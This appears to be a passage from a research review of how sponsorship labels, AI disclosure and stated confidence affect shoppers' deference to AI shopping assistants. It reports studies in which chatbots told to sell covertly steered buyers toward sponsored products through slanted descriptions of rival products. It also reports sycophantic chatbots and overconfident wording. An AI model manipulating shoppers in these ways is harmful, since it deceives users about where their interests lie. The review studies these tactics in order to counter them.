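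*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which concerns when a shopping agent may buy without asking, uses scenarios of this kind. Each changes one feature of an otherwise favourable purchase, such as making it a final sale, or setting the price at 90% of the buyer's budget or 20% above it. An experiment that gave shoppers these choices with real money, and a chatbot that sometimes recommended the worse product, would show whether higher stakes make them more careful or only more anxious for advice.

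## Does disclosing sponsorship or AI involvement reduce deference?

Disclosure is an easy way to help shoppers judge advice, because it gives them information about an adviser that they could hardly find themselves. An assistant can disclose that it is a machine, that a seller has paid to promote a product, or that its owner gains if the shopper picks one product over another. A notice can reduce a shopper's deference only if they learn something new from it and can work out how to respond.

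### Telling people that the adviser is a machine

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines versus Humans*, analysed a field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a telephone sales call from a chatbot or a human worker. When customers did not know the caller was a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation reduced purchase rates by more than 79.7%, which would put the chatbot no higher than the inexperienced workers.

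The calls were highly structured, so the sales pitch should have been much the same whether or not customers knew they were talking to a chatbot. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop in sales to customers perceiving the disclosed chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. Sales fell less when the disclosure came later, and less among customers who had used AI before.

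Many more people have used AI since 2019, so the effect would probably be smaller now. Those customers also had not asked for a call and may well have expected a person, whereas someone who opens ChatGPT to ask about headphones knows it is an AI. Some of the lost sales may have come from people who did not want to talk to a robot, which is different from hearing its advice and giving it less weight.

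By 2024 the findings on AI labels were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought its source was less competent, but their intention to use the advice did not change.

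Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) measured changes in opinion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and asked again after they had read an argument for it. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote every argument, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

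The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. Even at the low end of that interval, the label would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the shift by about one point, which could be due to chance. Among older readers, though, support rose about three points less with the AI label than with the human one. Few readers missed or doubted the AI label, since 94.6% of those who saw it believed it. But it described the AI as an expert, which may have offset some of the suspicion a plainer label would cause.

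A label on a live conversation did no better at reducing the chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for a set position. Some saw no label, while others saw a card marked "AI-generated" before the chat and a banner throughout it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the experiment ruled out a difference of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

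Almost everyone noticed the label, but people knew they were talking to an AI without it. Between 98% and 99% of people in every group, including the one with no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly three in ten of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested more detailed warnings. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A banner saying only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

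The two specific warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their view of its objectivity by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably change how strongly people believed they were in the right or whether they meant to repair the relationship. But the contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The estimated effects on feeling in the right were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much smaller than some of the effects on trust, and their confidence intervals reach about 0.2, so a modest protective effect is still possible.

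Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may fail because people don't think it applies to them. Users also can't tell from the words "may agree with you" whether the chatbot is flattering them at that moment. Nora would have the same difficulty with a banner warning that her shopping assistant may favour some products.

### "Sponsored" labels on products

The best evidence on labels in shopping is the second experiment by Salvi and colleagues, run in February 2026. All 803 readers chose an e-book with help from a chatbot instructed to sell sponsored books. The catalogue and the five models were the same as in the January experiment.

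The researchers warned 400 of these readers in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and showed them the word "Sponsored" beside each promoted book. For the other 403, they told the chatbot to be subtle and hide its intent.

| | January: persuasion, no label | February: warning and labels | February: hidden persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 404 | 400 | 403 |
| Chose a sponsored book | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
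| Persuasion rate, compared with search | 50% | 43% | 24% |
| Detection accuracy | 17.9% | 35.1% | 9.5% |

The sponsored share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The two shares have standard errors of 2.4 and 2.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points (√(2.4² + 2.5²)). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1. The labels may have had no effect, or they may have removed almost a third of the chatbot's 38.8-point advantage over search.

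Salvi and colleagues would have needed roughly 1,200 readers in each group to detect a real fall of 5.7 points with the usual statistical power. The groups also came from two experiments run three weeks apart, so differences between participants could have widened or narrowed the gap. Still, even if disclosure had the largest effect within the interval, about 49% of readers would have chosen a sponsored book, more than twice the share in the search group.

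The detection accuracy of 35.1% is surprisingly low, given that the sponsored books were labelled on screen. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers saw the labels but ignored them when judging whether the chatbot was biased. The wording of the question may also have lowered the score. It asked about bias or steering, so a reader who thought openly labelled promotion was fair could answer no, which scored zero. The figure probably understates how many people noticed the labels.

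Readers who had seen labels then learned the full purpose of the study, which was still news to some of them. The share who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by 5.0 percentage points, about as much as among readers who had seen no labels.

When the chatbot hid its persuasion, the sponsored share was 20.5 points lower than when it persuaded openly, but still 18.3 points above search. Only 14.6% of readers reported any bias when the persuasion was hidden, compared with about 11% in the January groups that faced no persuasion.

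The models concealed the promotion by toning down their sales talk. In January, they linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes 65 percentage points more often than other books, but in the hidden condition the gap was 33 points. They also gave the other books flat, minimal descriptions more often than sponsored books, and that gap shrank from 42 points to 8. Such changes statistically account for more than half of the lost influence, although the researchers did not assign the tactics at random.

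In the randomized February experiment, the share of readers who bought sponsored books was 14.8 percentage points higher with the labelled chatbot than with the hidden one. A seller that must use labels but can persuade as hard as it likes could therefore steer more shoppers than one that tries to avoid detection.

### What the label leaves out

A "Sponsored" label marks one product, but a persuading chatbot also changes how shoppers see the others. In the e-book conversations, the descriptions of the unsponsored books carried no label, but caveats and dull wording in them predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praise did.

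Suppose Nora would rate the $90 headphones 8 out of 10 and the $140 pair 7 if she had a fair account of both. The assistant praises the $140 pair highly, which raises her rating of it to 8, and mentions that some people find the $90 pair tight, which lowers her rating of it to 6. When she sees that the $140 pair is sponsored, she discounts the praise completely and returns that pair to 7. But the remark about the $90 pair still looks impartial to her, so she leaves that pair at 6 and buys the $140 pair.

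Salvi and colleagues give a similar explanation. They argue that readers could tell from the label that a product was sponsored, but not that the chatbot's arguments were an attempt to persuade them. The label did not restrain the chatbot either. The models used nearly the same tactics with labels as without, and wrote 64 more words about sponsored books than about others, compared with 67 without labels. They also added a new tactic, occasionally presenting sponsorship as a sign of a book's quality or relevance.

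If slanted descriptions of rival products account for much of an assistant's influence, making it treat every option alike may help more than a disclosure label. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested prompts that users could add when a model had been instructed to nudge them towards sponsored products. The strongest prompt, about thirty tokens (words or pieces of words) long, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and to zero for two OpenAI models. A table has the same columns for every product, which probably leaves less room for faint praise of the rivals. The test measured only the models' recommendations and included no shoppers.

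### Telling people what the adviser's owner gains

A conflict of interest exists when an adviser benefits from a choice that may not be best for the person choosing. Disclosure is the standard remedy. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah found in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest included it, even when the policies differed in other ways.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make things worse when the adviser is human. Clients who learn of the conflict generally discount the advice, but not by enough. The adviser may also exaggerate more after disclosing, because he feels entitled to push once he has warned the client and because he expects the client to discount his advice.

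Suppose Karl needs a 200-euro coffee machine. A salesman who doesn't mention his commission recommends one for 240 euros, and Karl buys it. A salesman who discloses his commission might recommend one for 280 euros. Karl would be on his guard and settle on one for 260 euros, spending 20 euros more despite being more careful.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, later tested the two reasons for exaggerating and found that both can make advisers' advice more biased. Experiments since then have not always found that disclosure backfires. Cain and Banker (2020) review this work in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and note that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may restrain advisers outside the laboratory. They are equally doubtful about the experiments in which disclosure helps, arguing that it works best when an experiment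 makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

Reputation might restrain advisers too. In Deck and Tracy's experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, advisers told clients about the value of jars of coins. The advisers gained if a client overrated a particular jar, but they also had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem of biased advice and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is likely to protect shoppers less when the adviser is an AI assistant, because shoppers seldom find out that a recommendation was biased, so a biased assistant keeps its customers.

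Disclosure can't make a chatbot feel less guilty about pushing a product, and the labelled e-book chatbots did not push noticeably harder than the unlabelled ones. But a company that has posted a notice might feel free to give its chatbot more aggressive instructions. The e-book study could not detect this because the researchers wrote the instructions for every group.

The strongest evidence that disclosing a chatbot's purpose can reduce its influence comes from a third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. These participants saw the AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. The notice reduced the estimated shift in opinion on all 60 issues.

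People who saw the instructions wrote slightly more messages after the two compulsory rounds than the group with no label (3.4 compared with 3.0), and they reported arguing back more in their heads. They also found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, but not significantly more annoying, since anger stayed low in every group.

The bank's chatbot in the index fund experiment kept its influence after a disclosure that did not reveal which fund the bank preferred. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, by contrast, told people exactly what the chatbot would push them toward. For Nora, "we earn more if you buy the $140 pair" would be more useful than "we may earn a commission".

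Cain and Banker's criticism applies here, however. The notice quoted an order to conceal the goal, which made the chatbot's deception about as obvious as possible, and few sellers would print such a notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the position, the method and the concealment order together, so it is unknown how much each contributed. A polite note about commission might have a much smaller effect. The participants were also forming opinions about policies, and a shopper who learns about a commission may still want the product.

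Sellers have little reason to volunteer this kind of notice, because people who saw the instructions found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the notice is reliable only if the organisation that writes it is honest, and that its effect may fade as people get used to it. They recommend making such notices binding and open to audit.

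### How assistants label advertising in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the ads had launched in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. In September, *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, described a further expansion to 31 European markets. *Just Ask for a Table* notes that Google extended ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries on its search pages, to desktop computers in May 2025.

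According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and on Go, the cheapest paid plan, may see advertisements, usually below the answer. The advertisements are labelled and separate from the answer. They run on different systems from the model that writes the answers, so advertisers cannot shape or rank what ChatGPT recommends. The page also states that an advertisement is not an endorsement. Users can see why they got a particular advertisement, hide it or turn off personalisation. They can avoid advertising by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages.

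A May 2026 screenshot in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, by the American advertising trade body NAI, shows a Volkswagen advertisement below ChatGPT's answer to a question about the best self-driving cars. The advertisement carried a sponsorship label, with a statement underneath that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. A link opened four screens of explanation. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026) reports that by the end of June the label had changed from "Sponsored", at the top left of the box, to "Ad", on the right of the individual advertisement.

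If the answers are as independent as OpenAI says, this arrangement avoids the main weakness of the labels in the e-book study. The model would not be steered to criticize the advertiser's rivals, so an ad below the answer would be more like the neutral chatbot, which listed sponsored books first without praising them and had little or no effect. But Nora cannot verify the answers' independence from her own conversation.

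There is little public evidence on how people respond to these advertisements. OpenAI reported in March that it saw no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but did not say what people bought. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares four positions for an advertisement with and without a sponsorship label, notes that researchers have done comparatively little systematic evaluation of the effects of disclosure.

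In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which people can chat with after clicking an ad. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents*, reports that users can explain what matters to them, ask follow-up questions and then follow a link to the business's website. The conversation is labeled and separate from the user's original ChatGPT conversation. The test was open to selected advertisers in the United States.

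A Sponsored Agent is the closest thing on the market to the persuading chatbots in the experiments. Its label is better than a label on a book because it covers the whole conversation, including anything the agent says about competing products. Nora would also know which brand the agent is promoting, as she would with the man from a headphone maker's stall. No one has tested whether that is enough for her to discount its advice properly. The e-book readers knew that their chatbot would promote certain books, and most chose one of them anyway.

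Sellers can influence AI assistants without paying their makers by tailoring web pages to what the assistants read and cite, and no advertising label covers this influence. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) proposes that assistants mark answers whose evidence has a commercial connection, which they would identify from signals such as affiliate links (which pay a website for the sales it sends) and sponsorship tags in a page's code.

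### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain. This disclosure made no measurable difference in their experiment, which they ran in the week before the rule took effect. The rule does not require disclosure of the chatbot's goal.

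Older EU rules on unfair commercial practices forbid search services from hiding that a seller has paid for a higher position in the results. These rules fit a ranked list better than a conversation, where a model can favour one product by how it describes the others.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the EU's regulation on political advertising a better model. It requires advertisements to be labeled as such, to name their sponsors, and to explain the main reasons for their targeting when they use personal data. The regulation does not govern chatbots, but under the same approach Nora would know who is behind a recommendation and why she is seeing it.

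The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act against deceptive advertising, including endorsements that hide a payment. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* recommends that policymakers extend these disclosure rules to AI answers and make clear that hidden commercial influence in an answer can count as deceptive marketing. This implies that the legal position was still unclear in mid-2026. Gallegos and colleagues cite two bills introduced in Congress in 2023, the AI Labeling Act and the AI Disclosure Act, that called for labels on AI-generated content.

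The paper on generative engine optimisation also warns against labelling too much, since shoppers may take a commercial connection as proof that the information is wrong. It recommends that companies first run controlled experiments on whether to show a label, how to word it and where to put it, and measure whether people understand the commercial connection and go on to look at alternatives.

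## Does an assistant's stated confidence change how far people follow it?

A sponsorship label alerts shoppers to a motive. An assistant can also tell them how sure it is, which suggests how far to follow its advice. This helps only if the assistant is right more often when it sounds surer, and if shoppers adjust their reliance by about the right amount in response to the wording.

"Confidence" can refer to the model, its wording or the shopper. Suppose Karl is choosing between two laptops and an assistant recommends laptop B. Researchers can often extract a language model's internal probability that its answer is right, but Karl sees only the wording. "B is the clear winner" conveys more confidence than "B may suit you better", whatever the internal probability was. Karl also has his own confidence in the laptop he was leaning towards.

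Calibration is the match between an adviser's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated assistant states 80% confidence in each of 100 recommendations, about 80 of them are right.

### What calibration is worth

Before he asks, Karl is 60% sure that laptop A is better, which leaves a 40% chance for B. The assistant recommends B and claims to be right 80% of the time. If B is better, the assistant will recommend it 80% of the time, and if A is better, it will wrongly recommend B 20% of the time. Karl can therefore work out the chance that B is better:

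(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.32 / 0.44, or about 73%

He should buy B. But if the assistant is right only 55% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.22 / 0.49, or about 45%, and he should keep A.

| How often the assistant is right | Chance that B is better, if Karl was 60% sure of A | Chance that B is better, if Karl was 80% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 23% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% |
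| 80% | 73% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% | 69% |

With two laptops to choose from, Karl should switch to the assistant's pick when its accuracy is higher than his confidence in his own choice. If the assistant is right 55% of the time but claims 80%, and Karl believes it and always follows its advice, he picks the better laptop 55% of the time instead of the 60% he would get on his own.

Calibration is most useful when an assistant's reliability varies. Suppose Karl chooses well 60% of the time on his own, and an assistant is right 80% of the time on half of his purchases and 55% of the time on the other half. If it sounds equally sure about all of them, Karl does best to follow it every time, and he chooses well 67.5% of the time. If it states its confidence accurately, he can follow it on the first half and trust his own judgment on the second, which raises the figure to 70%. An assistant that always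 stated 67.5% confidence would be well calibrated but would not help him tell its better recommendations from its worse ones.

The calculation assumes that the assistant is equally reliable whichever laptop is better. If the assistant would recommend B either way because the manufacturer pays for the recommendation, Karl has learned nothing from the recommendation and should stay at 40%, however sure the assistant sounds.

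If an assistant says it is 80% sure but is right only 55% of the time, shoppers seldom get the feedback that would show them the difference. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* cites earlier experiments with human advisers in which people relied more on advisers whose confidence better matched their accuracy.

### What readers infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's explanations let readers judge when it is right. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants, all living in the United States, each saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some got four-option exam questions on subjects such as physics and history, and others got trivia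 questions.

For the exam questions, the researchers took the model's internal probability from the likelihoods it assigned to the letters A to D. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

They then paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often confidence was higher for the right one. Guessing would score 50%.

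| Model and questions | Model's internal probability | Readers of its usual explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models had useful information about their own reliability, but very little of it reached readers. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and readers had no way of knowing this. The choice of questions can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

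A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers were most confident when the model wrote that it was sure, less so when it was "somewhat sure", and least when it was not sure. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% on the paired comparison with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

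Steyvers and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability of being correct. They did this by keeping only the responses where the two already matched. With these responses, readers' confidence followed the models' accuracy more closely, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, though. Participants had followed the model in 82% of responses. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Learning that an adviser is unsure helps only people who have something better to rely on. If Karl knows nothing about laptops, he may still do best to follow an assistant that is right 55% of the time.

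Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound too sure. Developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer long, detailed explanations. Once a model has given an answer, it may also tend to continue with text that supports it. The three models are now old. Newer ones are right more often, so readers' optimism would be less mistaken, but greater accuracy alone does not make the wording a better guide to whether an answer is right.

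### Saying "I'm not sure"

People rely much less on an answer when the assistant expresses doubt about it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it. They relied on it 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% after "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% after "I'm completely sure it's". Phrases that sound similar could get quite different results, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident". Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

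Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested the effect of expressed doubt in a more realistic setting. In September 2023, 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could look things up. Most also saw answers from a search assistant, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. For one group, half of the assistant's answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and for another, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

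| Group | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| Assistant, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Assistant, first-person doubt on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Assistant, impersonal doubt on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person doubt reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal version had smaller effects that could be due to chance.

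Kim and colleagues added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so the doubt was unrelated to whether an answer was right. It helped because the assistant was wrong half the time and people who doubted it could check elsewhere. On questions where the assistant expressed first-person doubt, 34% of participants said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search, compared with 23% when it expressed none.

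Doubt also made people reject some correct answers, as a breakdown of the same two groups shows:

| Participants who answered correctly | Assistant right, no doubt | Assistant right, doubt | Assistant wrong, no doubt | Assistant wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person wording | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal wording | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Doubt expressed in the first person lowered people's accuracy by 3.0 points when the assistant was right and raised it by 8.4 points when it was wrong. Adding doubt at random would therefore improve people's answers only if the assistant were wrong more than about 26% of the time (3.0 / 11.4), or about 43% with the impersonal wording. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an accurate assistant should not express doubt about everything. If it is wrong one time in twenty, adding doubt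 at random would lead people to reject more good advice than bad.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to keep their assistants from expressing doubt. People who saw first-person doubt rated their intention to use the assistant at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among those who saw none. Some ways of expressing doubt may not put buyers off. Kim and colleagues cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that "probably" persuades better than "possibly", and "I feel like" better than "it feels like". A seller can also use doubt selectively, as the e-book chatbots that tried to persuade did when they attached caveats mainly to books they were not promoting.

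Later studies that showed people an AI's uncertainty have had mixed results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw the AI's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched answers, and the quality of its explanation mattered more.

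The way a system displays uncertainty may explain some of the conflict. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared three displays in a large experiment. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at finding its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer lowered people's confidence in their own final answers. Marking uncertainty on the relations stated in the answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they treated the markings as a substitute for checking. A shopping assistant that put a question mark beside one specification could likewise make a shopper less careful about the rest.

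*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised test with 400 people who solved logic problems or estimated quantities from images. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test. But these methods generally did not help people rely on the AI when it was right and on themselves when it was wrong, and some participants grew more confident after making bad decisions.

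### The buyer's own confidence

People who are more confident in their own answer follow advice less. In a study reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their first answer to a reasoning problem from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

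That pattern is sensible if people's confidence reflects how often they are right. Suppose Karl says he is 85% sure of laptop A, but people who feel as he does are right only 60% of the time. When an assistant that is right 80% of the time recommends B, he works out a 41% chance that B is better and keeps A. The correct figure, using 60%, is 73%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

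Confidence also affects whether people ask for advice at all. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 people to write plans, which have no single correct answer, for four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. Participants first rated their confidence in themselves and in AI for each event, and could then press a button to see a plan written by GPT-4.

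Participants requested the AI's plan for 81% of the events. Of the 200 participants, 126 asked every time and 16 never did. Participants asked more often and followed the advice more closely when they had more confidence in the AI, and less often and less closely when they had more confidence in themselves. The researchers measured how closely people followed the advice by comparing the wording of the submitted plans with the AI's. When participants had requested the AI's plan, 53% of submitted plans were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 5% when they had declined it.

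The setting encouraged people to ask the AI for advice. The advice was free and took a couple of clicks, and the $10 prize for the most complete plan for each event favoured long AI answers. A shopper has to think of asking an assistant first, and some participants said they had never thought of using AI to plan an event.

The researchers had secretly removed one important step from each AI plan. Only 15% of people who took the advice included that step in their own plans, compared with 30% of those who declined it. Those who declined may have been better planners to begin with. But the plans of people who took the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for those who declined, so the advice improved their plans overall, even though most still lacked the removed step. A shopper who uses an assistant's list of things to look for in a laptop might benefit in the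 same way but never notice that the list left out weight.

In a second study, Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to receive the AI's plan or not. Those who received it became more confident in the AI and in themselves.

An AI's stated confidence can also change how sure people feel. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), a randomised experiment, found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed, and that the effect could last after they stopped working with the AI. For most of them, the shift made their self-confidence match their accuracy less well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their decisions about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Their ratings differed less between correct and incorrect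 advice, by about 0.14 points.

This undermines Karl's calculation, which treats his own 60% as separate evidence. If an assistant that always sounds certain has made him surer of his own judgement, he may give his next initial choice too much weight, and if it has made him less sure, he may defer to the assistant too easily.

### How sure shopping assistants sound

The authors of *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* measured how firmly current assistants word their product advice. In September 2026 they put 117 real shopping questions, such as which phone has the best camera, to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Among answers that named a product, these shares used two kinds of firm wording:

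| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Products shared by two answers to the same question | 18% | 29% | 42% |

The last row gives the percentage of products named in either answer that appear in both. If each answer names five products, 18% means they share one or two, and 42% means they share three. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the researchers counted two spellings of a product's name as different products.

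ChatGPT thus worded its recommendations most firmly and changed them most often. If it wrote "my pick" only when one phone was clearly better, it should usually pick the same phone when asked again. The changing picks suggest that the firm wording reflects style more than how sure the model is. An assistant could reasonably name different phones if several are equally good, but a shopper would not know that from the words "my pick".

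*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* searched older chat records and found 56 questions from people who were plainly about to buy something. The first reply contained a qualifying phrase in 32 cases (57%). The study identified these phrases by matching replies against a list of words, so a phrase could be a warning about a product's battery rather than a doubt about the recommendation.

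Neither study measured what shoppers did next. Kim and colleagues found that first-person doubt had a stronger effect than impersonal doubt, and they warn that first-person certainty may likewise increase over-reliance. If so, ChatGPT's style would produce more deference than Gemini's for the same product. No one appears to have tested this by changing only how sure a current assistant sounds and recording what people buy.

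### "80% sure you will like it"

Almost all the evidence on stated confidence comes from questions with a right answer, so it should carry over fairly well to the factual parts of a purchase, such as whether a laptop can run a certain program. If an assistant says it is 80% sure about that, the buyer can find out whether it was right, and researchers can check whether about 80 of a hundred such statements were right.

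Suppose an assistant tells Nora it is 80% sure that she will like the $140 headphones. Researchers could take this to mean that four out of five buyers with similar needs were happy with them, and check whether that is true. But if nine out of ten such buyers were happy with the $90 pair, she could be told the truth and still choose the worse pair. Nora needs to know how likely she is to prefer one pair to the other. Few buyers try both, so sales records and reviews contain little evidence of whether an assistant is well calibrated about such preferences.

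Kim and colleagues note that the probability of a model producing a particular text may not be what users mean by uncertainty. They suggest that the chance that the answer is correct or meets the user's needs would be a more useful measure. For example, a model may be very likely to name a famous brand of headphones because so many people write about it, but that probability is little help in predicting whether the headphones will hurt a particular shopper's ears.

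A shopper's own certainty is harder to interpret when the choice is a matter of taste. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30. Some tasks had correct answers, and others depended on people's preferences, such as how much money to give to someone else. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then chatted with an AI before deciding.

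The AI gave 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after the chat than people who had no chat, and this was as true of matters of preference as of factual tasks. In both kinds of task, people who had talked to the AI were also more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Their answers in the factual tasks improved by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the extra confidence was justified. Matters of preference had no correct answer, so it is impossible to tell how much of the extra confidence was justified there.

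Kim and colleagues describe a study in which Radensky and colleagues built a music recommender that showed its confidence through words and colours, and varied how accurate those signals were. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging over-reliance, though some people may still have relied on the recommender too little. Listeners can judge a song within minutes, so the result may not carry over to headphones, which take longer to judge.

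## How should assistants be designed and tested?

Six design changes could limit the harm that shopping assistants do when people defer to bad advice. Researchers have tested only some of them with people:

| Design | Tested with people? | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Keep sales goals away from the model that recommends | Yes, with e-books | Ads elsewhere, a fee or fewer messages |
| Describe all options at equal length and with equal candour | No, only on models | More to read |
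| Show alternatives and the reason for the ranking | Only in part | More to read, and sometimes false reassurance |
| Ask what the buyer wants first | Yes, in imagined decisions | Less checking of the answer |
| Add a pause or a second opinion | Yes, but not for costly purchases | Delay, annoyance and some good advice rejected |
| Let users adjust the recommendation | Hardly, mostly on models | Users have to know what to ask for |

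### Keep sales goals away from the model

A company gives its assistant a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't see. If the prompt leaves out which products earn a commission, the model cannot favour them for that reason. The e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues are the best evidence that these instructions affect buyers' choices, because the chatbots clearly changed which books people picked only when they were instructed to sell.

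Much weaker hints also change what models recommend. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants. The system prompt encouraged but did not require them to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models may behave differently.

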